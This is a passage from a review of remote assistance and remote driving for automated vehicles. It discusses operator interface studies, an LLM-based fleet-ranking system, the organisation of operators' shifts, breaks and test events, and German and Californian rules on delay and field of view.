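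In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) built and tested a tablet interface for giving vehicles commands. It had 175 linked screens, with buttons such as "Progress Slowly" and "Reroute" that changed with the situation. Fourteen specialists tried it over a video call, thinking aloud as they dealt with police blocking the road, a busy junction and an obstacle such as a fallen tree. Twelve had extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army, and the other two had helped to develop such systems.

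All but one participant considered commands a realistic and desirable way to control a driverless car. One estimated that commands would be enough in seven out of ten cases and the rest would need manual driving. At the busy junction, four preferred a steering wheel because they wanted the car to react at once if something like a motorcycle appeared.

Several specialists also asked for changes to the "Progress Slowly" command. One could not tell whether the car would creep forward a fixed distance or continue until something stopped it. Behind the van, a short move could let the operator see round it, but a longer one could take the car into the path of the bus. A line on the video showing where the car will stop would remove the doubt.

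Overall usability was 2.8 on a scale where 1 is best and 7 is worst, about the same as the average of 21 other studies. Information quality scored somewhat worse than that average (3.5 against 3.0). The study did not measure errors, workload or situation awareness, and participants could not judge another vehicle's speed from the still images. The study suggests that experienced people accept the idea of commands, but it does not yet show that commands are safer or faster than steering. Tener and Lanir point out that the operator still has to watch the car carry out the command, so the time saved may be small.

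Another tool in their interface changes how the ADS classifies an object. The operator selects the object on the screen and labels it as free space, a static object or a dynamic object. This would suit the case of the British trial car that stopped for exhaust smoke, because the operator could correct the mistake without taking over the driving.

Because a wrong label could be dangerous, the researchers propose that the operator should be able to overrule the ADS about a shadow or a solid line on the road, but not about a physical obstacle such as a wall. This limit is sensible in principle but difficult to build. If the ADS mistakes a shadow for a wall, it will reject the operator's correction unless it has other evidence to distinguish the two.

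### Marking hazards

A display can help the operator perceive what matters in the picture by drawing attention to it. *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience* (Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner, 2024) tested this with 37 people at a remote-driving station in Coburg, as part of a project on automated shuttles in northern Bavaria. Each person watched 15 real street videos of about 30 seconds, nine of which contained a hazard. Some hazards were marked with a box, some with a box and a warning sign, and some were not marked.

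The videos showed three kinds of hazard. In some, a visible person did something that suggested trouble, such as walking while looking at a phone. In others, somebody stepped out suddenly from behind a parked car. The rest showed only an object that suggested possible danger, such as an empty pushchair beside a trailer.

Participants rated the task as easier with boxes, with average difficulty falling from 2.7 without markings to 2.2 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The warning sign made no further difference. The boxes did not significantly change participants' ratings of how critical the situations were.

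More usefully, participants identified the hazard more often with a marking (p = 0.012). When the researchers looked at each kind of hazard separately, the improvement was significant only for objects such as the pushchair. This is plausible, because most people will notice without help when a woman steps into the road. The p-values are approximate, though, because the test seems to have treated 333 answers from 37 people as independent.

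Six participants found the boxes around these objects misleading, and seven did not see an empty pushchair or parked bicycles as a hazard, although a child could have been hidden nearby. A box can draw an operator's attention to a pushchair without showing why it matters. A few words, such as "child may be near", might explain the danger better than a warning sign.

Srinivasan and colleagues recorded reaction times but did not analyse them in this paper, and did not test wrong or missing markings. An operator used to the boxes could stop searching the rest of the picture and miss a cyclist the software failed to detect. The videos were recorded in advance, so pressing the brake brought up the researchers' questions instead of slowing a vehicle. The researchers noticed that people became less careful over time. Shi and colleagues cite another study of marking road users, which concerned remote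 assistants in bad weather.

Alerts can use touch as well as sight. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people rated their own awareness higher with touch signals than with a screen alone, without more workload. Such ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

### Showing why the car has stopped

Operators' comprehension of a situation depends partly on knowing what happened before they connected. Waymo's remote assistants can rewind the video. Mutzenich and colleagues proposed a short automatic summary of the preceding seconds but did not test one.

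The main design problem is that a ten-second replay at normal speed delays the operator's answer by ten seconds, in which time a cyclist at 15 mph covers 67 metres. At four times the speed, the replay takes 2.5 seconds and is probably still slow enough to show the courier climbing out of the van. The live picture should stay visible beside the replay, with a clear label on each, or the operator may approve a path through a gap that has since closed. A replay would help an assistant or a monitor with a stationary car, but a remote driver should watch it before taking control.

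A vehicle can also report why it has stopped. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied such messages in remote monitoring. Twenty-four people in Coventry watched video from three, five, seven or nine vehicles at a time and decided which vehicles needed help from another operator. Each video feed came with a reason for any stop, such as "Stopped In Congestion", and a timer showing how long the vehicle had been still. A green border meant that the vehicle was moving, amber that it predicted that the stop would be temporary, and red that it could not determine whether it could continue. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds.

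In each trial, Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert for the last event of one vehicle. Without it, participants called for help significantly more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not. The researchers had expected participants to miss more problems instead. They conclude that the alert reassures people that the vehicle is aware of its situation, which reduces their urge to intervene. But the alert also reassured some people when they should have acted.

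Another possible explanation is that participants concluded something was broken. Without the alert, the border did not change when the vehicle stopped, so a stationary car seems to have kept the colour that meant it was moving. The missing alerts also always came at the end of a trial, when people may have behaved differently anyway.

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to call for help (r = 0.83). Just over half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out, which participants could not see. Some asked for a camera inside the vehicle or more messages about the passengers' progress. A message like "passenger still boarding" would be easy to add and would remove a common reason to doubt the car.

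One research recommendation is to show a message when the vehicle is performing as expected and none when it is unsure. This seems risky in a real control room, where a lost connection would also produce no message. An explicit "I cannot tell whether I can continue" message would be safer.

### Showing uncertainty and the planned path

The coloured borders are a crude display of uncertainty. A more detailed display might show "parked 55 per cent, queuing 45 per cent" next to the van. Unlike "confidence 55 per cent" on its own, this would tell the operator which two possibilities to distinguish.

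A confidence percentage only helps if it is well calibrated, so that the ADS is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. Even a well-calibrated ADS can report high confidence and be wrong about something it has rarely encountered. If it reported 98 per cent confidence that exhaust smoke was a solid object, the 98 per cent would give the operator a reason not to question it. The Munich experts' low rating for a confidence score may reflect such doubts, but it does not show whether a good display of uncertainty would improve operators' decisions.

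For projection, the operator needs to see what the car will do next. Tener and Lanir drew a band on the road ahead of the car that followed its intended path and grew longer as it drove faster. They also displayed traffic signs from further back along the road, which one specialist praised because an operator arrives "from nowhere". Several other specialists wanted a map they could explore or a small one always visible beside the video. None of this shows whether people predicted the traffic any better. Graf's predictive display modestly improved remote driving, but the test had no moving traffic.

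A planned path on its own can also mislead the operator, because it shows where our car will go but not that the bus will get there first. The display would need to mark where both vehicles will be in, say, three seconds, and the operator would then depend on the ADS's prediction of the bus.

The operator has only a few seconds to take in all these additions. Three of the specialists said the video dominated the display so much that they might miss a warning at the edge of the screen. This is a reason to put information on top of the video, but too many boxes and lines would hide the street.

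### The question is part of the interface

A remote assistant looks at the street to answer a question. A question such as "Is the van parked?" directs their attention to the van and invites a one-word answer, which is quick to give and which software can use directly. But a one-word answer doesn't let the assistant add that a courier is about to step out, and they may never look for the courier.

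An open question, such as "Why is this vehicle stationary?", lets the operator report something that the designer did not foresee. But it takes longer to answer, and the ADS must interpret free text, which may introduce new errors. A short list of answers is a reasonable compromise for common cases. The choices for the van could be "parked", "waiting in traffic", "broken down", "something else" and "cannot tell".

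Each question should also cover only one thing. The Austin prompt combined the type of vehicle and its signals, so "No" was ambiguous. It might be better to ask what the agent can see, for example "Are the red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?", and let the software apply the traffic law. A reviewer could then tell whether perception or comprehension had failed, although two questions take longer to answer than one.

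"Cannot tell" matters because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Suppose an agent thinks there is a chance p that the bus's signals are active. Driving past active signals does harm C, and waiting a little longer costs W. Answering "No" is only worthwhile if

p × C < W

If driving past is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, the agent should answer "No" only when p is below 0.1 per cent. When an agent is 90 per cent sure that the signals are off, p is still 10 per cent, but an agent with only two buttons may well press "No" because that answer is more likely to be right.

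The car also needs a sensible way to respond when an agent answers "cannot tell". It could stay where it is and send the question to a second agent, or change its camera's view if it can do so safely. Agents may overuse "cannot tell" if their employer blames them for mistakes but not for delays. They may avoid it if the employer ranks them by speed, and the button would then help very little.

### When the machine suggests the answer

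A prompt can also include the ADS's assessment, as in "Van appears parked. Confirm?" This saves time when the assessment is right, but when it is wrong, the operator has to notice the error and reject it.

Bogg and Birrell's experiment provides some evidence that people rely heavily on a vehicle's messages when deciding whether to help it. Participants helped 92 per cent of the time when the vehicle sent a request, and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. The message influenced their decision more than how long the vehicle had stood still.

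These percentages show that an operator's judgement may add little to the vehicle's own, but they don't prove over-reliance, because operators should follow correct messages and the paper does not report separately on the cases in which the vehicle was wrong. Suppose an ADS proposes the wrong answer to 100 questions out of 10,000. Operators who check each answer independently and miss 5 per cent of the errors let five through, whereas operators who accept 90 per cent of the wrong answers let 90 through.

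When a mistake could injure someone, the operator could answer before the screen shows the ADS's answer. If the two answers differed, the question would go to a second person. This would be too slow to use for every request, and pointless when the ADS has no answer, but the few extra seconds would be justified for a question about a stopped school bus, for example.

In Colley and colleagues' experiment, participants were quickest when they chose from paths the car suggested, but nobody knows how many would have noticed a bad suggestion. Repeating the experiment with one in twenty suggested paths leading into a closed lane would reveal more about safety than measuring usability again.

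### Software that ranks vehicles and describes scenes

Some researchers want software to decide which vehicle the operator looks at. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a remote monitoring system in which each car sends its planned path, the road layout and a list of what it has detected. A language model then writes a short account of the scene, explains and evaluates the plan, and rates from 0 to 10 how urgently a person should look. A plan that is safe but inefficient should score 5, and an immediate danger should score 10.

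The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for uncompressed images from all the car's cameras, so a company could check a large fleet continuously. The model took 4.4 seconds on average to respond on a single graphics processor. This is acceptable when a car is stuck, but too slow when a child runs into the road.

The researchers tested FleetAgent on 1,982 recorded scenes with plans that people had checked and rated. They counted a failure when the model's urgency score was lower than the human rating or more than two points higher. FleetAgent failed in 12.1 per cent of scenes, compared with 13.6 to 16.1 per cent for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, depending on the form of its input.

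That result is less impressive than it seems, because about 85 per cent of the scenes contained the path of a real human driver and only 289 contained a plan that the researchers had altered. If the raters gave every human drive a 0 and every altered plan a higher score, a program that always answered 0, and so never alerted anyone, would fail in 14.6 per cent of scenes. The paper does not report how the ratings were distributed or compare the model with such a program. It also combines missed dangers and false alarms in one figure, though an operator would want to know them separately.

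The written accounts were weaker than the scores. An automatic judge accepted 56 per cent of them, compared with 79 per cent of those from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that model had helped to draft the reference answers. Neither figure gives a true error rate, because the judge can reject a good account or accept a wrong one. The tests used only recorded data, and Peng and colleagues leave trials with operators to future work.

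A language model that receives only the car's own list of objects also cannot alert the operator to what the car has missed. For our double-parked van, the list could include its position and predicted movement, but it has no obvious place for the hazard lights or open rear door. If the ADS predicts that the van is about to move off, the summary may wrongly describe the car as waiting in a queue. An operator who reads this first could then look for signs of a queue in the video, and would no longer provide the independent view that the company wanted.

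Reading a summary also takes time. At 240 words per minute, a 60-word summary takes 15 seconds to read, but Waymo says a whole request takes only a few seconds on average. A remote driver in the middle of a manoeuvre could not read one. For a remote assistant, a single line with the reason for the stop and a link to the relevant seconds of video would be quicker to read and easier to check.

A wrong ranking is harder to notice than a wrong summary, because the operator never opens the video of a car that the software ranks at the bottom. Bogg and Birrell's participants rarely intervened when a vehicle did not ask for help, even though its video was in front of them. A company could have operators inspect a random sample of the low-ranked cars. If they inspected 500 and found no problems, the share of these cars with problems would probably be below about 0.6 per cent, which could still mean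 as many as 18 cars in a fleet of 3,000.

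## How should the work be organised to keep operators engaged?

An operator who is ten hours into a night shift can misread even a good display. Employers can try to prevent such errors by changing how long operators work, how they mix tasks and who checks their answers. Most experiments on these measures were done in other jobs, such as screening airport luggage, flying aircraft and treating patients, so how well the results apply to remote operators depends on how similar the jobs are.

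### A shuttle at an unclear junction

*Understanding teleoperation* (Nick, Damm and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that covers the remote environment, the operator, and the organisation of the work, including breaks and shifts. In one scenario, an automated shuttle stops at a city junction with poor sightlines and ambiguous right-of-way markings because its ADS cannot interpret the scene with confidence. An operator receives an alert, looks through the shuttle's cameras and drives it across remotely.

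The demands of the task depend on the environment. Here the request comes without warning, and its cause is unclear at first. Other road users keep moving, and passengers want to know what is happening. The operator has to control both steering and speed, and it may be dark or the weather may be bad.

When looking at pictures of a junction, the operator picks out what matters, combines it in working memory into a model of the junction, then chooses a response and carries it out. Because attention is limited, the operator can miss a detail, such as an approaching cyclist, and leave it out of the model. The operator also draws on long-term memory of similar junctions, which helps unless this one works differently.

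Nick and colleagues distinguish the load on an operator from the strain it causes, which depends on the operator's fatigue, abilities and experience. A break does not reduce the load of handling a junction, but a rested operator may cope with it better. The way a company divides tasks affects the load, because it determines whether the operator is also watching other vehicles.

The framework is useful for listing causes, but it cannot yet predict how much a given break would help. The paper that proposes it does not test it or specify how to measure attention and mental resources. The paper also warns that findings from traditional control rooms do not transfer directly to remote operation, where requests vary more and people switch context more often.

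### Breaks and rotation

Breaks help with both the vigilance decrement and ordinary tiredness. When people alternated half an hour at Mackworth's clock with half an hour of rest, they kept detecting the double steps about as well as in their first half hour. In *Rest breaks and accident risk*, Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003) found that factory workers who had about two hours between breaks were roughly twice as likely to be injured in the last half hour before a break as in the first half hour after one.

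These results apply best to remote monitoring. A remote assistant may have quiet spells between requests, but waiting at a desk for an alert is probably less restful than leaving the room.

The companies gave Senator Markey the following details in their letters of February and March 2026. These are their own accounts, and practices may have changed since.

| Company | Usual shift | Breaks | Training |
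|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and others of unstated length | Coursework, shadowing and assisted practice |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including lunch | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch | Multi-day bootcamp, simulation, then supervised work with live vehicles |
| Motional | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 60 days |
| Nuro | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Structured programme of unstated length |
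| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, at most 5 days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch | Classroom, driving and simulated cases |
| Waymo | 9 hours, for example 5 am to 2 pm | Agents can log out when tired | A certificate for each type of request, renewed every six months |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | "Regular" breaks and lunch | Extra training for new tools or service areas |

May Mobility's schedule is the closest to the research, although its 75-minute stints are still more than twice as long as Mackworth's half hour. If Tesla spaces its three breaks evenly, its operators sit for almost two hours at a time.

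Aurora's shifts are the longest. In the early 2000s, Folkard and colleagues pooled studies of industrial accidents and estimated that accident risk was a little over a quarter higher on 12-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones. That estimate may not apply to Aurora's specialists, who answer requests from trucks and do no physical work. They also alternate between three and four working days a week, which leaves more days for recovery. Interiano wrote that they must leave their workstations during breaks, but did not say how often they get breaks.

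Waymo's agents can log out whenever they feel tired, and software then reassigns their work. This is flexible but, unlike a fixed break, it depends on tired agents noticing their own fatigue. May Mobility also has managers assess each agent before the shift and remove anyone who seems too fatigued.

Operators also need to feel safe reporting fatigue. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report it, and May Mobility treats removal for fatigue as non-disciplinary. Tesla wrote that operators who report symptoms do not have to continue, but also that drowsy or fatigued driving may lead to termination. An operator who is unsure which rule applies may not report fatigue.

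Rotation means moving people between tasks during a shift. In *Brief and rare mental breaks keep you focused*, Ariga and Lleras (2011) found that two short switches to a memory task prevented performance from declining during a 40-minute watching task. Helton and Russell (2015) later found in *Rest is best* that rest restored performance better than other tasks did. A fleet monitor may therefore benefit from switching to answering requests, but should still get a proper break.

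### Enough to do, but not too much

Giving operators regular decisions addresses the out-of-the-loop problem. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a similar idea in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using a flight simulation in which software monitored the engine gauges. Participants who took over this task for ten minutes partway through later noticed more of the software's failures than those who relied on the software throughout.

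A company could have its fleet monitors answer requests for part of each hour, or ask assistants to choose a path before they see the ADS's proposal. Letting a bored monitor drive a car remotely would be a poor way to apply the finding, because it would replace a working ADS with a person who relies on delayed video.

Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024), in *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, point to two risks to human reliability: underload while monitoring and overload when taking over in a critical situation. A manager who looks only at average workload could miss both, because an operator who is idle for 50 minutes and overwhelmed for ten has a moderate average for the hour.

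Extra work can also distract operators. *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload during Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance*, a 2025 study from DLR, used a secondary task to raise operators' workload and found that their performance fell. Paperwork might keep operators busy without keeping their attention on the street. Reviewing recorded requests is closer to their job, and software could hide the recording as soon as a live request arrived. The best amount of extra work for a remote operator is still unknown.

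The companies mostly try to remove distractions. Aurora limits irrelevant conversation and personal devices, Waymo bans personal electronic devices from its operations floor, and May Mobility blocks general web browsing. These rules make sense for continuous monitoring. They may matter less for people who wait for alerts, since the bored drone operators in Cummings and colleagues' experiment still answered prompts. A silent room could also make a quiet shift more tedious.

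### Estimating workload from the body

Asking operators how busy they feel interrupts them. The DLR researchers instead estimated workload from operators' pupils and skin. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and skin conducts electricity better when a person sweats slightly more.

The reported statistics imply 37 participants, if each experienced all three levels of workload. Both signals differed clearly between levels on average, but software that used them to identify the level was right only 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among three equally common levels. At that accuracy, a system that stopped sending requests to operators it classified as overloaded would often choose the wrong ones.

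Studies of drivers have produced better results. Meteier et al. (2022) used skin conductance and breathing to distinguish three levels of mental load in automated driving. Their software reached an F1 score of 0.713 out of a possible 1, which reflects both the share of cases of each level it found and the share of its labels that were correct. He, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported 97.8 per cent accuracy when they combined eye tracking with heart rate and skin conductance.

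The three results are hard to compare because accuracy depends on the task, on how different the levels of workload are, and on whether the software was trained on data from the same person. The DLR software identified workload levels without being tuned to each individual. A control room would need this ability when a new operator starts. *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning* argues that good results with pilots and drone operators do not show that a method works for air traffic controllers.

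Heart activity may also give some indication of awareness. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* cites work by Mehta and colleagues on offshore well controllers. The researchers used heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, and found that higher mental load went with lower situation awareness.

However, the signals can be ambiguous. The tower paper also cites evidence that pupils get smaller as fatigue increases, so the pupils of a tired operator with a difficult request might look normal. Pupils also respond to light, and an operator may switch from a sunny street to a dark one within seconds.

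### Test events, from luggage to streets

Airport screeners search for weapons that almost never appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this problem by asking people to look for tools in pictures of objects. People missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

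In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people mainly became more reluctant to report them rather than less able to see them. Short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, with immediate feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again.

Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener has to report it. The screener then gets a message that it was a test, even if they missed the weapon. The method makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback they rarely get in real work, since a screener who misses a real weapon may never find out.

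A company could do something similar by adding a recorded stall to a monitor's map or a recorded request to an assistant's queue. For example, an assistant might have to say whether a bus's stop arms are out when the software already has the correct answer. The assistant's answer must never reach a vehicle, and live requests must take priority. One test for every 50 live requests would give assistants 2 per cent more requests to answer. A remote driver should not get test events while driving, but could get them in a simulator.

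Research on luggage screening applies only partly to remote operation, because a bag can wait while someone searches it again. A test with a still picture would leave out much of the remote operator's work, such as deciding whether to rewind the video or look behind the car.

Operators might also start to expect tests. An operator who sees 20 planted problems and one real one in a month may treat the real one as another drill. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring the same response to every problem before revealing whether it was a test. They would also have to hide clues that a problem is planted, such as summer leaves on the trees in December. How strongly remote operators would come to expect tests is an open question.

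A perfect test score for one month does not reliably distinguish an operator who misses 5 per cent of problems in the long run from one who misses 10 per cent. With 20 test problems a month, the first has a 36 per cent chance of catching them all and the second has a 12 per cent chance.

None of the seven companies told the senator that it inserts test events into live work. Tesla's team leads audit random help requests, and Waymo checks samples of its agents' work. Zoox wrote that it regularly tests its tacticians but did not describe the tests. Audits don't teach operators to expect tests, but a random sample will include few rare and dangerous questions.

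### Practising rare emergencies

Practice addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but how people practise matters. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that they had rehearsed many times. The pilots responded almost faultlessly when an emergency unfolded as it had in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when it came unexpectedly.

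This finding probably applies to remote operators, because they also have to recognise an emergency before they can use their training for it. A trainee who knows that today's lesson is about collisions does not need to recognise one. Trainers could instead hide a collision among routine requests and change the street, the weather and the position of the injured person each time.

Some of the training that companies have disclosed could help keep operators engaged. Waymo's simulations include playback of real events. When an agent could have handled a request better, May Mobility creates a simulation from it and discusses it with that agent. Operators can use recordings to practise answering questions, but remote drivers also need a simulator in which the car and other traffic respond to their steering.

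Motional's 60 days of training include classroom lessons, closed-course practice and supervised work. The company did not specify how many hours trainees spend on rare emergencies, so the length of the training is little indication of how well it prepares them for those emergencies. No company published how well its trained operators perform in unexpected emergencies.

### Specialist teams and second opinions

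When a specialist team handles one type of request, each member gets more practice at it. If 70 operators shared 14 serious collisions a month, each would handle one every five months on average, whereas each member of a team of seven would handle two a month. However, specialisation leaves fewer operators available for each type of request, which can lengthen waits.

Waymo has a team for collisions, contact with the police and other complex events. Grabbe and colleagues describe a different division of work, based on a review of the tasks. A dispatcher monitors the fleet and coordinates help, while a remote operator releases, guides or drives individual vehicles. This could protect the remote operator from interruptions while driving, but the dispatcher would still face long quiet spells.

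The two also need to know who decides what. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) lists role awareness, communication and leadership among the factors that affect how people and an ADS work together. It draws on research from other industries and does not test particular teams, so it is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for choosing a team structure.

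A second opinion is meant to catch one operator's mistake, including a hasty approval of the ADS's plan. Grabbe and colleagues use a general estimate that people err in 1 to 30 per cent of interventions such as choosing a path. If two operators each erred 10 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. But if half of those errors had a shared cause, such as glare on the same camera, both would be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time.

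*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow faulty automation or miss events it did not report. Sharing responsibility may have made each person less careful. A second operator should therefore answer without seeing the first operator's answer, and preferably use a different camera if another one shows the scene.

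Requiring two independent answers would suit a question about a stopped school bus, but not a remote driver who has to brake. None of the seven companies described such a requirement, although Motional and Zoox have supervisors available to help.

### When a case changes hands

A briefing helps the next operator understand the situation when they take over. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) reports on nine children's hospitals that introduced a standard handover at shift changes, with training and written summaries. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent across 10,740 admissions. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

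Many remote requests last seconds, while a hospital patient may stay for days. A new assistant can answer a simple question just by looking at the video. A briefing is more useful after a collision or during a long road closure, when the video may not show what has already happened.

For our double-parked van, the first operator might write, "Courier behind the van. Bus approaching. No path approved." The next operator should repeat back the important points and check them against live video, because the courier may have moved. With remote driving, the vehicle should be stationary before the handover, and the software should show clearly which operator has control.

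Several companies have ways to pass work between people. Zoox can transfer sessions to another centre, and Tesla's operators in Palo Alto back up those in Austin. The shifts in Waymo's example overlap by an hour, which leaves time for a briefing, but Waymo did not mention using it for one. None of these companies explained what the next operator learns about an unfinished case.

### The stress of being monitored

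Watching for rare events is already stressful, according to *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, a 2008 review by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews that Nick and colleagues cite. Tests, audits and body sensors could add to the strain they are meant to help manage.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined studies of electronic monitoring in many kinds of jobs. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (r = 0.11) and had almost no relationship with performance (r = −0.01). This suggests that measuring people will not by itself make them perform better. A well-designed test with feedback could still help, because these averages cover very different methods and workplaces.

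Remote operators already work under close observation. May Mobility records their screens for whole shifts, and Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Waymo measures agents' speed and accuracy, and suspends their certification immediately after a mistake until they retrain. Suspending them keeps an agent with a dangerous misunderstanding away from live vehicles, but it may discourage agents from reporting errors that nobody else has noticed.

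Aurora wrote that it investigates how a user error happened and may change its tools or procedures in response. A company could retrain the agent without punishment and also check whether the screen, the question or the length of the shift contributed to the mistake. It could also use body signals to find tasks that overload most people, while keeping the readings out of individual performance reviews.

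## What do laws and standards require?

Companies decide whether to use most of the breaks, tests and displays described so far. Few laws mention situation awareness. The laws mostly regulate things that affect it, such as delay, the operator's view and the number of vehicles per operator. Nearly all the precise limits apply to remote driving, with few for remote assistance and hardly any for monitoring alone.

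### Who counts as a remote driver

Germany has separate rules for remote assistance and remote driving. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre the ADS proposes or switch the ADS off. The act does not set the number of vehicles per supervisor. The federal transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr) regulates remote driving through its *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. The ordinance makes the person at the remote station the legal driver while they control the vehicle or should be controlling it.

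California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules for remote drivers and remote assistants on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed its definitions to match SAE J3016 after companies objected to its draft. Koopman's argument about traffic lights therefore applies to the California rules too. The rules define a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the dynamic driving task, and under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, that task includes recognising and classifying objects. An agent who reports whether a bus's signals are active could arguably meet this definition, although the definition's examples are steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear. The classification matters because remote drivers need more driving experience and a cleaner record than remote assistants.

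The two definitions also differ on where the person can be. Germany's covers only people outside the vehicle. California's only requires a remote driver to be out of the driver's seat, so it would include someone steering from the back seat, who would still feel the slope and the braking.

Other jurisdictions have set fewer rules about what the operator must see or know:

- The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles provides for a "remote intervention operator", who may help the vehicle but not drive it.
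- Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator for journeys with nobody in charge on board, and leaves most of the operator's duties to later regulations.
- Japan has allowed driverless services under permit since April 2023, with a designated supervisor who may work remotely.
- China's transport ministry issued a trial guide in December 2023 that requires at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis.

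In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that the British government ban remote driving when the driver cannot see the vehicle directly, unless someone on board can take over or the company has special permission. It was concerned about unreliable connections, cyberattacks and poor situation awareness. It also wanted to ban remote driving from abroad, where British police could not easily enforce the law.

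The table compares Germany's rules for remote driving with California's rules for remote drivers and assistants. The California column is based on the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. "None listed" means the briefing mentions no such rule.

| | Germany, remote driving | California |
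|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.2 s for video and command together, with lower speeds above that | None listed |
| View ahead | 210° wide and 40° high for cars and light vans | None listed |
| Top speed | 80 km/h | None listed |
| Vehicles at once | One | None listed |
| Working time | The ordinary limits on driving and rest | Remote drivers of heavy vehicles: 11 hours of driving within 14 hours on duty |
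| Licence | From the EU, the wider European Economic Area or Switzerland, held for three years | Remote drivers: a licence for the type of vehicle, held for three years. Assistants: any valid licence. Foreign licences count for both |
| Location | Germany | Any country |
| Training | Eleven topics, taught by the vehicle's keeper | Training and certification for the assigned task |
| Lost link | The vehicle must stop safely by itself | The company must describe how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition |

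### Germany's limit on delay

The German limit of 0.2 seconds adds video delay, from the camera to the finished picture on the monitor, to command delay, from the operator's controls to the motors that move the steering or brakes. A longer delay does not end the drive, but the station has to warn the driver and calculate a lower speed:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 / total delay in seconds

A delay of 0.25 seconds means slowing from 50 km/h to 40 km/h. The 0.38 seconds assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example would mean slowing to about 26 km/h.

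The formula keeps the distance the car covers during the delay constant, at 2.8 metres in both cases. The total stopping distance is shorter at the lower speed, despite the longer delay, because the car covers less ground while the driver reacts and the brakes work. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking, it falls from about 30 metres at 50 km/h with a 0.2-second delay to about 23 metres at 40 km/h with a 0.25-second delay.

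If the delay is still above 0.2 seconds once the car has slowed down, the station must repeat the calculation from the new speed. With a steady delay of 0.25 seconds, the permitted speed would drop from 50 km/h to 40, then 32, then 26, and so on. Read literally, the rule therefore prevents a company from running a service at a constant lower speed with a constant delay of 0.25 seconds.

The human-factors evidence is broadly consistent with the ordinance's limit of 200 milliseconds, but limits of 150 or 250 milliseconds would fit the same studies almost as well. Neumeier and colleagues found worse driving at delays of around 300 milliseconds, and people controlling a mobile robot first performed significantly worse at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. A limit of 200 milliseconds leaves some margin below both results, though the ordinance does not explain the choice.

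A more practical weakness is that the measurement ends when the command reaches the motors. In the 5G experiment described earlier, steering delays reached 750 milliseconds, mainly because of the vehicle. A slow steering motor could therefore make a car hard to control even if its official delay was below 200 milliseconds. The ordinance also does not separately limit variation in the delay. Drivers cope better with a constant delay, but one that keeps jumping between 50 and 190 milliseconds would still comply.

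The driver's screen must show the current delay, the car's lane and path, and its estimated stopping distance. Graf's experiment offers some support for this requirement, since a similar display slightly reduced the number of cones people hit.

### What the remote driver must see, hear and feel

Germany requires a wider view than the nearly 180 degrees a driver sees without turning their head. Only objects that would also block a driver's view, such as windscreen pillars and wipers, may interrupt it. Separate views must cover the areas that mirrors normally show and the space behind a reversing car. The ordinance bases its requirements for these views on United Nations regulations for ordinary vehicles.

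A wide view should help a remote driver notice a cyclist beside the car, and participants in the Scania simulator study complained that their view was too narrow. But that study did not test a wider view, and none of the experiments covered so far compared 210 degrees with a smaller angle such as 150. A wider view also contains more data, which can increase the delay or require heavier video compression.

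The picture must let the driver clearly identify moving and stationary objects at a suitable distance, even in the dark, but there is no minimum number of pixels. This approach is probably better than a pixel minimum, because compression or glare can ruin a picture with plenty of pixels. Inspectors still have to decide what distance is suitable, and whether the object to be identified is a black car or a pedestrian in a dark coat.

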